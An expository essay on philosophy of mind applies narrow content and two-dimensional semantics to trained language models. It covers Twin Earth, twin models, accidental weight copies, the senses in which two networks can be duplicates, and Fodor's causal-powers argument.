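# Narrow content and two-dimensional semantics for trained neural networks

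## What is narrow content, and why would a neural network need it?

Narrow content is meaning that depends only on what is inside a thinker. A perfect copy of a person would share the narrow content of all that person's thoughts, whatever its surroundings. Philosophers have disputed since the 1970s whether any meaning is narrow in this sense. They had people in mind, but the dispute also applies to large language models, the neural networks that produce the text in chatbots. One advantage of studying these models is that, unlike people, they can be copied exactly. Two-dimensional semantics is a family of theories that give a single thought two kinds of truth conditions. David Chalmers, who developed the version most relevant to minds, holds that one of the two is narrow.

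The content of a mental state, such as a belief or a wish, is how it represents the world as being. For example, the belief that water is liquid at room temperature represents a certain substance as having a certain property. A belief's truth conditions are the circumstances in which it would be true, in this case those in which water is liquid at room temperature.

A property is intrinsic if it does not depend on a thing's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* uses the example of a penny. Its shape is intrinsic, but its being in somebody's pocket is not, since an exact duplicate must have the same shape but could be lying in a drawer. Narrow content is content that the thinker's intrinsic properties fix entirely, so every exact duplicate shares it. Wide (or "broad") content depends partly on the thinker's history or surroundings. If two exact duplicates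 can have thoughts that differ in content, then not all content is narrow, and two famous arguments each offer such a pair. They challenge what most people would probably guess, and what Descartes seems to have supposed when he argued that his beliefs could be just as they were even if the world were nothing like them.

### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Hilary Putnam (1975) challenged an assumption he found in nearly all traditional philosophy of mind, that a genuine psychological state does not presuppose the existence of anyone except the person who has it. He called states that meet this condition narrow and the rest wide. Jealousy as we ordinarily understand it is wide, because Ann can be jealous of Bob only if Bob exists. Putnam argued that a speaker's narrow states do not determine the extension of her words, meaning the set of things the words are true of.

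Putnam imagined a planet somewhere in the galaxy that is almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The liquid that falls as rain, fills the lakes and quenches thirst there is called "water", but it is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets, and would correct themselves once they had analysed the liquid.

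Putnam then moves both planets back to about 1750, before chemists on either could have done the analysis. Oscar, a typical English speaker on Earth, has a counterpart on Twin Earth who duplicates him down to his feelings and interior monologue. The two have the same beliefs about what each calls "water". Yet Oscar's word applies to H2O and his twin's applies to XYZ, a difference that scientists on the two planets would have needed about fifty years to discover. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", because the twins share an inner state but their words have different extensions, so the inner state does not fix the extension.

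Putnam's argument depends on whether "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750. If the word then applied to any clear, drinkable liquid found in lakes, both Oscars meant the same by it. Putnam answers that a person who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and that finding out what counts as the same liquid can take any amount of scientific work. A speaker on Earth in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect. This answer relies on what Earth's lakes contained as well as on the speaker's intentions. If some of them had held H2O and others XYZ, the word would have covered both.

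Two further examples do not require everyone on a planet to be ignorant of the difference. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His concepts of the two trees were exactly the same, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms. He also imagined a Twin Earth where pots and pans are made of molybdenum and the names "aluminum" and "molybdenum" are swapped. An ordinary buyer of pans on either planet would be in the same state of mind as her twin, while any metallurgist could tell the metals apart.

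Putnam was writing about words, but other philosophers soon extended his argument to thoughts. If Oscar's twin has never seen, touched or heard of water, it is hard to see how he could believe that water is wet. His belief is about XYZ instead.

### Arthritis

Tyler Burge (1979) reached a similar conclusion in *Individualism and the mental* without relying on exotic chemistry. In the first of his argument's three steps, a patient has many true beliefs about arthritis: that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, accepts the correction and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

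Burge next imagines the patient living a physically identical life in a different community. He has the same body, the same pains and the same inner speech, and he hears and says the same word forms at the same moments. The only difference is that doctors, dictionary makers and informed laymen there apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments, including the kind he has in his thigh.

In the last step, Burge concludes that the patient in this imagined life has no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" in his community does not mean arthritis, and he has no other word that does, so he could hardly have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true. His physical history is the same in both lives, but the contents of his thoughts differ.

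The content of Oscar's thought depends on his natural surroundings, while the content of the patient's thought depends on his social surroundings, because he defers to people who know more about what his word covers. Burge gave parallel examples with sofas and contracts, which are not defined by a hidden chemical structure. If those examples work, many words unlike "water" also have wide content.

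### Three responses

Gabriel Segal, who rejects both arguments, introduced the labels now in use. Extreme externalists, including Burge, Robert Stalnaker and Robert A. Wilson, conclude that all or nearly all content is wide and see little use for a narrow kind. Extreme internalists, including Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Segal himself, hold that the examples fail and that ordinary content is already narrow. Segal finds it odd to say that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh has the concept of arthritis. He thinks the patient has a different concept, which English has no word for, and wrongly attaches it to the word "arthritis".

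Moderate internalists accept the examples but hold that many states have narrow content as well as wide content. Most of the literature in favour of narrow content comes from this camp, including the work Jerry Fodor and Brian Loar did in the 1980s. Moderate internalists have the most to explain, because they cannot identify narrow content with ordinary meaning and so must say what it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, philosophers now rarely question Burge's view that most representational states depend partly on relations to things outside the individual, and moderate internalists can accept this too.

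### Weights, activations, tokens

A neural network is a large calculation. Each of its units, or "neurons", multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer to the next layer. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −2 that receives 6 and 1 gets 3 − 2 = 1; if it receives 4 and 1, it gets 0. Training sets the weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes an algorithm that makes small adjustments to the weights, example after example, so that the network does its task a little better each time. A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list. Given "To be or not to", a good model puts most of its probability on "be". Developers then usually train the model further on sample conversations and human ratings, which changes the weights again.

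After training, a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed. When a user types a prompt, the model turns it into tokens and the tokens into lists of numbers, which pass through its layers to predict the next token. To write a longer text, the model adds the predicted token to the prompt and computes again. The values that the neurons compute along the way, called activations, differ with every prompt. For example, the same weights produce one pattern of activations for the word "bank" after "she rowed to the" and another after "she took out a loan at the". A philosopher can therefore look for content in what training has stored in the weights or in what the activations carry. Fintan Mallory urges philosophers to keep the two apart in *Formats of representation in large language models*.

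Narrow content becomes an issue for neural networks because a description of a network's neurons and weights doesn't mention the world. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) with an invented program, SmartCredit, that scores mortgage applicants. A rejected applicant learns that it has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, but none of this explains why its output "550" is a verdict on her credit. The developers trained the program to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same starting network might have learned to guess people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the content of AI systems is wide. Mandelkern and Linzen make a related argument about language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They argue that a word's reference can depend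 on its natural history, the chain of use that ties it to things. Because people who talked about water wrote the training text, a model's "water" may refer to water.

If that is right, the model's words get their reference from outside the model, through its training data, and it is unclear what the weights contribute. Some critics discussed by Millière and Buckner would say that the weights hold only statistics about words, with no meaning. An externalist can say that the weights are one link in a chain, and that other links determine the meaning. Anyone who hopes to learn what a model means by examining the model alone needs a better answer than either of these, and narrow content is the obvious candidate.

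### Twin models and an accidental copy

In one thought experiment, engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a language model on the same text, word for word, and these twin models end up with the same weights. The writers on Earth were writing about H2O, and those on Twin Earth about XYZ. Chalmers gives a version with physically identical language users in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) and sees no obvious reason why it should not extend to language models.

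The training text has to predate chemistry. A modern corpus on Earth contains many versions of the sentence "water is H2O", and its counterpart on Twin Earth contains "water is XYZ" in the same places, so models trained on the two would have different weights. Putnam moved his example back to 1750 for the same reason.

Researchers have recently built models close to what the story requires, though most have cutoffs that are too late. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on English text from 1700 to 1913, but the composition of water was in textbooks long before 1913. The earliest cutoff among the documented English models is 1875. There is more old text to work with in Chinese. Alex Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a small model on a corpus after removing every book labelled as Qing dynasty, leaving mostly text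 from before 1644. A twin of that model would have learned the character 水, "water", from text by people who drank XYZ.

However, it is hard to keep later material out of old text. Liu's first attempt at a corpus with an 1840 cutoff contained a reign name from 1875–1908 more than 2,600 times, and even after thorough cleaning one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. For twin models, a leak matters if it mentions what water is made of, or anything that would have gone differently on the two planets once chemists knew. Twin models don't need an early cutoff if they concern a substance whose nature is still unknown. Astronomers do not know what dark matter is, so a present-day model could have a twin on a planet where dark matter is something else and every observation so far has come out the same.

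Whether the same text would really yield the same weights is a practical question with a fairly good answer. The developers of *OPEN-1B* (2026) designed a training run for exact replay, with one fixed stream of text that reaches the model in the same order however many machines share the work. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), repeated runs of much smaller networks on the same hardware gave weights that matched to the last bit. A survey of the problem in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) adds that such exactness generally fails across different types of processor or versions of the software. The engineers on Twin Earth therefore need the same chips, code and random seeds as ours, which a thought experiment can simply grant them. (Matching weights still leave open what else two networks must share to be exact duplicates.)

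Oscar's twin cannot be an exact duplicate of him, because most of a human body is water and the twin's body would contain XYZ instead. Putnam's elm and pan examples avoid this problem, but the water example became the famous one. Twin models also avoid it, because their weights are numbers and contain no liquid. The cooling pipes in the two data centres hold different liquids, but those liquids are not part of the networks.

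The second case involves no training. A machine writes random bits to a disk, and they happen to match the Earth model's weights exactly, producing an accidental copy. This will never happen. Liu's largest model has 983 million weights, or about 15.7 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, so the chance of matching them all at random is about one in 2 to the power of 15.7 billion. But the case only requires that such a copy be possible. For any prompt, the accidental copy would compute the same activations and next-token probabilities as the Earth model.

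Wide theories assign different contents to the three networks. If reference follows the history of words, the Earth model's "water" refers to H2O and its twin's to XYZ, while the accidental copy's refers to nothing, or at most to whatever its users mean by the words they type. Many of the theories of representation that Millière and Buckner survey also imply that the copy's states represent nothing. They hold that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that functions come from a history of selection, such as evolution or learning, which the copy lacks. Yet an engineer who received the three files without labels could not tell them apart. Is there a meaning that all three networks share, and if so, what fixes it?

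## What counts as an exact duplicate of a trained network?

Because exact duplicates must share narrow content, any claim about a network's narrow content depends on what counts as a duplicate of it. For people the idea is fairly clear: a duplicate has the same kinds of molecules in the same arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, if dualism is true, a duplicate must also share a person's nonphysical intrinsic properties. A trained network is harder, because it is a process in a chip, a file of numbers and a mathematical function all at once. Two networks can match as functions and differ as files. There are at least four candidates, from the strictest to the loosest:

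| Sense of duplicate | What the two networks share | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Every intrinsic property of the running machine | Surroundings and history |
| Computational | Weights, code, number format and tokenizer, and so the same activations | The machine |
| Rearranged | The same hidden units, apart from their order and scale | Individual weights and activations |
| Behavioural | The output for every input | Everything inside |

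The looser the sense of "duplicate", the more pairs of networks count as duplicates, and the harder it is for content to be narrow. If all behavioural duplicates share some content, then all physical duplicates share it too, but the reverse does not follow. Narrowness in the physical sense alone is a weak result. Even if a model's words changed meaning whenever an engineer moved it to a newer chip, their content could still be narrow in this sense, since physical duplicates have the same kind of chip.

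### Copies on different machines

In a footnote to *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever ask whether two copies of one neural network are internal duplicates if they run on computers with different computational power. They leave the question open but suspect that the notion of an internal duplicate, though perhaps well understood for people, becomes "much more elusive" for AI systems.

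Hardly any two real networks are duplicates in the physical sense. Even twin models qualify only if the chips on both planets match atom for atom. But computational power seems like the wrong thing to care about, since a slow machine can do the same sums as a fast one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program for an ordinary processor that imitates how several models of GPU, the chips that usually run language models, round their numbers. The program reproduced the intermediate values of a language model with about four billion weights, bit for bit. The processor and the GPU are built very differently, yet they compute the same activations. Anyone who thinks that content depends on which numbers a network computes should count the network running on the processor and the one running on the GPU as duplicates.

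### What a weight file leaves open

Two networks with the same weights can compute different functions, so sharing weights is not enough to make them computational duplicates. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, treat a network as a function of its weights and its input together, and the architecture determines which function that is. Suppose a file contains only the numbers 2, 3, 1 and −1, with nothing to indicate how to read them. One program reads the first two as the input weights of two hidden units and the last two as their output weights. Each unit applies ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. The network then computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x), which is −x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another program reads the same file one unit at a time, so that the first unit has input weight 2 and output weight 3,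 and the second has 1 and −1. That network computes 3·ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), which is 5x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The bits in a file represent numbers only under a chosen format. Language models commonly use two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, which divide the bits differently between a number's exponent and its fraction. The same bits can mean 1 in FP16 and 0.0078125 in BF16.

To handle words, a network also needs a third component, the tokenizer. The network receives and returns token numbers, and a separate table links those numbers to pieces of text. Mallory suggests that some of this coding is purely nominal, meaning that the structure of the codes doesn't correspond to the structure of what they stand for. If an engineer swaps the table's entries for "water" and "sand", the weights stay the same, and so do the activations for any given series of token numbers. But when a user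 asks whether water is wet, the network now receives the number that used to stand for "sand", and the user may read in reply that water is dry. If the engineer shuffles the whole table, the output is gibberish.

A codebreaker could probably work out much of a shuffled tokenizer table from the network's predictions, because the number for "the" would appear wherever English needs "the", but she could do so only because she knows English. The weights and architecture fix a pattern among numbered tokens, and the table connects that pattern to words. For a copy to be accidental, then, its code and tokenizer must match by chance, as well as the weights stored on disk. An engineer who runs those weights with the Earth model's code and tokenizer is supplying two products of the Earth model's history.

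### Rounding

Copies with the same weights, code and tokenizer can still give different answers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0 if the computer does the addition first, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, and as 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. How a GPU splits up its sums depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests it is processing together. Batch size varies with how busy the server is, so the same prompt sent at different times can get different replies, even when the software always picks the most probable token.

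The effects can be large. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, one model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve. In FP32, a format with twice as many bits, its accuracy did not vary. The answers diverged where two tokens were nearly tied. In one example, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

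A change of number format alone can have the same effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, and between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. For one small model, 19% of the answers to a set of school maths problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. That model's two versions wrote identical text for only 26.2% of a set of programming tasks, but their programs had the same outcome on 97.6% of them.

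This randomness is avoidable. Cankaya found that runs matched to the last bit once he fixed the GPU model, the software, the number format and the batch size, even on different physical cards rented from different companies. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that gives the same bits on different generations of GPU.

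A strict definition of computational duplicate would therefore have to include the order of the additions. That seems too strict for a theory of meaning, since it is hard to believe that the content of "water" changes with server load. It is more reasonable to say that both runs approximate one exact function and that any content belongs to the function. The large differences come after one token has changed and the two runs have begun to process different text, when they are like duplicates that have received different inputs.

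### Is a lookup tool inside the model?

Cappelen and Dever also ask whether a database that an AI system regularly consults counts as internal or external to it. The extended mind hypothesis, on which a notebook that someone relies on can be part of her mind, raises the same question for people.

Suppose twin models can each search an encyclopedia, and one encyclopedia describes water as H2O while the other describes it as XYZ. If the encyclopedias count as part of the systems, the systems are not duplicates, and we should not expect them to share narrow content. Otherwise, they are duplicates that receive different information.

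A network's present state should include all the text it has processed so far, whoever wrote it. Two running models are then duplicates if they have the same weights and code and have processed the same tokens. An encyclopedia entry counts only once the model has looked it up. We treat people in much the same way, since owning a book doesn't change someone until they read it. Drawing the boundary where tokens enter the network would exclude the encyclopedia and the user, but it would also exclude most of the reasoning of many recent models, which write out long chains of reasoning and then process that text as further input.

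This rule covers what a model is thinking at a given moment, but it works less well for what a system would say if asked. A system that always checks its encyclopedia before answering a chemistry question has reliable dispositions that the network alone lacks. A theory that defines content by dispositions therefore has to specify whether it means the network's dispositions or the whole system's.

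### Reordered and rescaled units

The network that computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x) has many duplicates with different weights. If x is 1, its two units have activations 2 and 3, and the output is 2 − 3 = −1. Swapping the units, along with their weights, changes the order of the activations to 3 and 2, but the output is still −3 + 2 = −1. Doubling the second unit's input weight from 2 to 4 and halving its output weight from 1 to 0.5 raises its activation to 4, but it still contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the output. Every weight in the file has now changed, from 2, 3, 1, −1 to 3, 4, −1, 0.5, but the network computes the same function.

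This works for any order and any positive scaling factor, but not for negative factors, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. In networks that use tanh, another common function, a unit's signs can flip but its scale cannot change, as Zhao and colleagues explain.

Language models are transformers, which alternate ordinary layers of this kind with attention layers. The units in each ordinary layer can change places independently of the other layers, according to *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025). Many current models use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so only some rescalings still leave the output unchanged. In the Llama family, each hidden value is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through a smooth "gate". *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that one can scale up the weights for the ungated number and scale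 down the output weights to match, as long as the gate's weights stay the same.

Attention layers let the model bring information from one token to another. Each layer has several heads. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each of the tokens it can attend to, uses the results to decide how much to take from each, and adds up the corresponding "values". Three kinds of rearrangement leave the result unchanged:

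- The heads can change places, since the layer simply adds their contributions together.
- A head's query weights can double if its key weights halve, because the head uses only the product of the two. The same is true of its value weights and output weights.
- Within a head, the coordinates can also mix with one another, if the partner weights undo the mixing. Rotary position embeddings, a common way to tell a model the order of the words, restrict this for queries and keys, although Kim shows that plain scaling still works.

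*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 reorderings that preserve the output of a tiny layer with two heads of width four, before any scaling or mixing. Some similar-looking changes, such as exchanging one coordinate between two heads or reordering the queries without the keys, do alter the output. For a single attention layer, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves under certain assumptions that two sets of weights compute the same thing exactly when each head's query–key product and value–output product match, up to the order of the heads. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes proving something similar for deep networks as an open problem, and there is no complete list yet of the ways two full transformers can be exact duplicates.

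A model's content presumably doesn't depend on the order in which a file lists its units. Rearranged duplicates should therefore share whatever content the network has, and this limits how researchers can look for it. Engineers often judge how important a head is from its gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if the weights changed slightly. Kim proves that rescaling a model can put its heads in any order of importance by this measure without changing any prediction. He made two such versions of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and used the gradients to choose 22 heads to remove from each. One version then scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about what guessing would achieve. Compression software already rescales models in this way, so two engineers with functionally identical models could reach different conclusions about which parts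 matter.

### The same function from different internals

ReLU(5x) − ReLU(6x) is also −x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, but no reordering or rescaling turns the earlier network into this one. Reordering and rescaling never change how much each unit contributes to the output, and for positive x the contributions here are 5x and −6x instead of 2x and −3x. The two networks are only behavioural duplicates. If someone removes the unit with the negative contribution, the original network and all its rearranged copies compute 2x for positive x, but the new network computes 5x. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent for everything an observer sees and still differ when someone intervenes.

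Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied a much richer example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They used small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. One of them, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues then trained a randomly initialised network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull, using conventional methods. The two pictures look the same.

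The hidden units of the two networks differ. Each unit's activations across the pixels form a picture, so the researchers could look at the whole computation. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only in the final layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, the mouth opened or one eye winked. In the trained network, the same kind of change distorted the skull. They call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It computes the shape of half a face in several separate places instead of one, and these computations interfere with others that should be independent.

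One objection is that the trained network might be the bred one with its features mixed together. Kumar and colleagues reply that many of the trained network's units show fine, disordered patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also varied the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how anyone describes the features, and the contrast between the networks remained. This is good evidence that the two networks differ by more than a rearrangement of features, but it comes from a few small networks that draw pictures, which the researchers call a toy domain.

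The evidence about language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it did not use one procedure for both. They concede that such signs are harder to find in newer models. Nobody can compare two language models on every possible prompt, so exact behavioural duplicates of them remain hypothetical unless someone constructs one by rearrangement.

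### Which duplicates the theories of narrow content need

Fodor based his argument for narrow content on causal powers, meaning what a thing can bring about, compared across the same circumstances. He wanted to explain behaviour by particular beliefs and desires, each with its own narrow content, so his account requires some way to match the inner states of one network with those of another. Behavioural duplicates can produce exactly the same text in any conversation, but this shared causal power doesn't by itself provide such a match. Rearranged duplicates can be matched because each unit has a counterpart, but the two skull networks may not allow this.

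Conceptual role theories identify a representation's narrow content with its part in inference and decision, so for them, what counts as a duplicate depends on what counts as an inference. If inferences are steps inside the network, rearranged duplicates share every conceptual role, but behavioural duplicates may not. If inferences are only patterns in which sentences a model will accept after which others, behavioural duplicates also share every role. The second definition is easier to test, but it doesn't distinguish working out an answer from looking it up in an enormous table.

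Loar and Segal give narrow states truth conditions of their own. Both are interested in how the thinker conceives of things, and Segal argues that people reason and act in the same way whether or not the kind of thing they have in mind exists. Neither has an obvious reason to care what make of chip a network runs on, so their theories can do without physical duplicates. But like conceptual role theories, they must specify how much of the reasoning inside the network has to match.

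Chalmers' case is the least clear. Narrow content in his theory is the primary intension, which gives a thought's truth value in each scenario, meaning each way the world could turn out to be as far as a priori reasoning can tell. Ideal reasoning settles these values, so they don't depend simply on what the thinker would say now. Behavioural duplicates say the same things now, but whether they would still agree after ideal reasoning depends on how the idealisation works. If it means improving the system itself, with more training or more time, then networks as different inside as the two skulls might reach different verdicts, and only rearranged duplicates or closer ones would be sure to share a primary intension. If it ignores the system's internal workings and considers only what follows from its present judgments, behavioural duplication may be enough.

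## Does explaining behaviour require content fixed from inside?

It only matters which networks count as duplicates if duplicates have some content in common. Jerry Fodor thought that they must, because psychologists could not otherwise explain why people do what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument of his book *Psychosemantics* (1987) in roughly these steps:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of the content they have.
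2. A thing's causal powers are intrinsic to it, so exact duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Wide content is not intrinsic, so exact duplicates can differ in it.
4. Therefore the content that explains behaviour is narrow.

Premise 1 is common sense. Oscar turns on the tap because he wants water and believes the tap will supply it. Premise 3 comes from Twin Earth. Externalists have mostly attacked premise 2, the claim about causal powers.

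One reason to accept premise 2 is that causes act locally. The liquid in a lake can affect what Oscar's twin does only by affecting his body, and his body is just like Oscar's. Another reason is that we compare causal powers in the same circumstances. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a 100-kilogram weight that someone on Earth cannot, but she is stronger only if she would lift more when both are in the same place. Likewise, Oscar gets water from his tap and his twin gets XYZ, but if they changed places, the twin would get water. A language model with access to a company's e-mail can send messages that the same weights on an isolated laptop cannot, but by the same test it isn't a more capable model.

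Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, discusses an example Fodor used to illustrate premise 2. Every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle while a certain dime of Fodor's lies heads up, and as a T-particle while it lies tails up. Fodor can therefore change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime. He thought that a physics with these categories would be "mad", because being an H-particle makes no difference to what a particle can cause. In his view, a psychology that puts Oscar's thoughts and his twin's into different categories makes the same mistake.

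One objection is that the twins do behave differently, since one asks for water and the other for XYZ. Fodor replied that the twins' brain states cause these requests too. If the requests count as different, the brain states must as well, which is absurd when the brains match molecule for molecule.

Egan replies with an example of two identically built telephone answering machines. One, designed for single people, plays "I love you. Please leave a message." The other, which the Isle of View Hotel bought, plays "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The sounds are the same, but a linguist would class them as different sentences, and nobody would conclude that the machines differ inside. The way we classify an effect can depend on its surroundings, so Fodor can't infer that the twins behave the same way from the fact that their brains are the same. Egan thinks the only problem with H-particles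 is that they explain nothing that ordinary physics doesn't already explain.

### Which relational properties matter?

By 1991 Fodor accepted that some relational properties do affect what a thing can cause. One is being a planet. An exact copy of the Earth drifting between the stars would not be a planet, because a planet has to orbit a star. Fodor also conceded that the difference between the twins survives a comparison in the same circumstances. Wherever the two of them speak, as Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, quotes him, "my utterance is a water request and his utterance is a twater request". ("Twater" is philosophers' shorthand for XYZ.)

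Fodor therefore needed a test that planets would pass and that H-particles and wide content would fail. He proposed that a difference between two causes is a difference in causal power only if its link to the difference in their effects is not a conceptual truth, meaning one that follows from the concepts alone. Kepler had to discover that planets move in ellipses, because this doesn't follow from the meaning of "planet". But H-particles take part in H-particle interactions by definition, and Fodor thought wide content failed the test for the same reason. If Oscar drills a well because of a thought about water, he is drilling for water, and his twin is drilling for XYZ. We can know this without research, since what someone is drilling for depends on what he has in mind.

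Stephen Stich pointed out a loophole in Fodor's test. Even if water is President Bush's favourite drink, it is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about Bush's favourite drink lead to drilling for water, so wide content would pass under that description. Fodor added a clause to rule out such redescriptions.

Baker's counterexample doesn't depend on the loophole. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In another community, the word that sounds like "jade" covers only jadeite. Two exact duplicates, one from each community, appear on their local quiz shows. Neither knows that there are two minerals. Each looks at a piece of nephrite and answers, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins the grand prize and the other loses. The outcomes differed because their beliefs had different truth conditions, and no conceptual truth links those truth conditions to winning, since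 the same answer outside a quiz show wins nothing. Wide content therefore passes Fodor's test.

One could reply that the losing contestant would have won with the same sounds on the other show, so the difference lies in the hosts' standards. But this again compares the contestants in the same circumstances, and Baker argues that any version of that comparison strict enough to exclude wide beliefs would also exclude other relational properties. The Earth's relational properties would be excluded, for example, because a copy of the Earth placed in its orbit would move just as the Earth does. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) adds that Fodor reads his new condition inconsistently, and that no consistent reading gives the results he claims.

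These objections seriously weaken the 1991 argument, and Fodor later gave up on narrow content. They show that doing science does not by itself require psychologists to use narrow content, though the concept may still be useful.

### Hearts and local causes

Burge agreed that causes act locally, but denied that this settles how scientists should classify things. He claimed that we classify thoughts partly by what they are normally about. Egan cites precedents from other sciences. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved again from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species.

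Burge compares the heart, whose function is to pump blood, with a similar, imaginary organ whose function is to pump waste. A surgeon might successfully replace one with the other, so the two organs would do the same things in the same body. Burge thinks it would still be reasonable to class them as different organs, because we usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment.

This reply works against Fodor's general claim about science, but it leaves open what a particular explanation needs. A physiologist explains why a heart beats faster under strain by describing nerves and muscle, and her explanation might fit the waste pump equally well. She needs to refer to the heart's function to say that it is failing, or to explain why animals have hearts. Similarly, an engineer who wants to predict a language model's next token can ignore the model's origins and study an accidental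 copy. But if she asks why the weights have their values, the answer is training data for the trained model and luck for the copy.

### The dispute over Marr's theory of vision

Both sides appealed to David Marr's theory of early vision, set out in *Vision* (1982). Marr asked how the visual system gets from flat images on the retina to three-dimensional shapes. The images alone don't contain enough information, because different scenes can produce the same image. According to Marr, the system makes up for this with built-in assumptions that are generally true of our surroundings. One of these, due to Shimon Ullman, is that a set of moving points is a rigid body if it can be interpreted as one. Ullman proved that three views of four non-coplanar points on a rigid body are enough to fix the body's structure. Most things around us are rigid, so a system that relies on this assumption will usually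 be right.

Burge argued that Marr's theory classifies visual states by what normally causes them. Suppose that in another world, with different objects or different optical laws, other things regularly caused exactly the same patterns in a person's eyes and nervous system. Her visual states would carry different information, so according to Marr's theory they would be different states, even though her physical history was the same.

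Gabriel Segal replied that the contents in Marr's theory are narrow and would stay the same in both worlds. Egan doubts that these contents would be useful. A content that fitted every possible environment would have to list every possible normal cause, perhaps an edge in our world and a shadow in another. She cannot see what such a list would explain that a plain description of the image would not.

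Egan herself holds that content is not part of Marr's theory. The theory proper specifies a mathematical function, a procedure for computing it and the biological hardware that carries out the procedure. Moving the person to Burge's other world would change none of these, and Marr surely meant his theory to remain true of her there. On this reading, talk of edges and surfaces is commentary that makes the mathematics intelligible. According to *Content Computation and Externalism*, most philosophers agree with Egan that content plays no part in identifying computational states, though they disagree about what other role it has.

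Burge could object that without the commentary it would not be a theory of vision. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, accepts this. The same device would compute the same function anywhere, but it would enable the organism to see only in some environments. To explain how people see the things around them, a theorist has to interpret the device's narrow states as representing those things, which gives them wide content. This is a problem for Fodor, because Egan agrees with him about the twins' inner states but does not need narrow content.

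### Syntax without content

In 1978 Stich argued that psychological explanations should use only properties that exact duplicates share, and that ordinary content is not one of them. He concluded that psychology can do without content altogether. Fodor, who wrote in *Psychosemantics* that he was in effect "prepared to give Stich everything except what he wants," concluded that psychology needs another kind of content.

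Stich wanted psychologists to describe the mind by its syntax, roughly as one describes a computer program that handles symbols by their form. Such a program can derive "P" from any string of the form "P and Q", whatever the letters stand for. Stich supposed that a theorist could pair a person's brain states with formulas so that the causal relations among the states mirrored the formal relations among the formulas. The theorist could then predict that someone in the state paired with "P and Q" will tend to enter the state paired with "P", without mentioning what either state is about.

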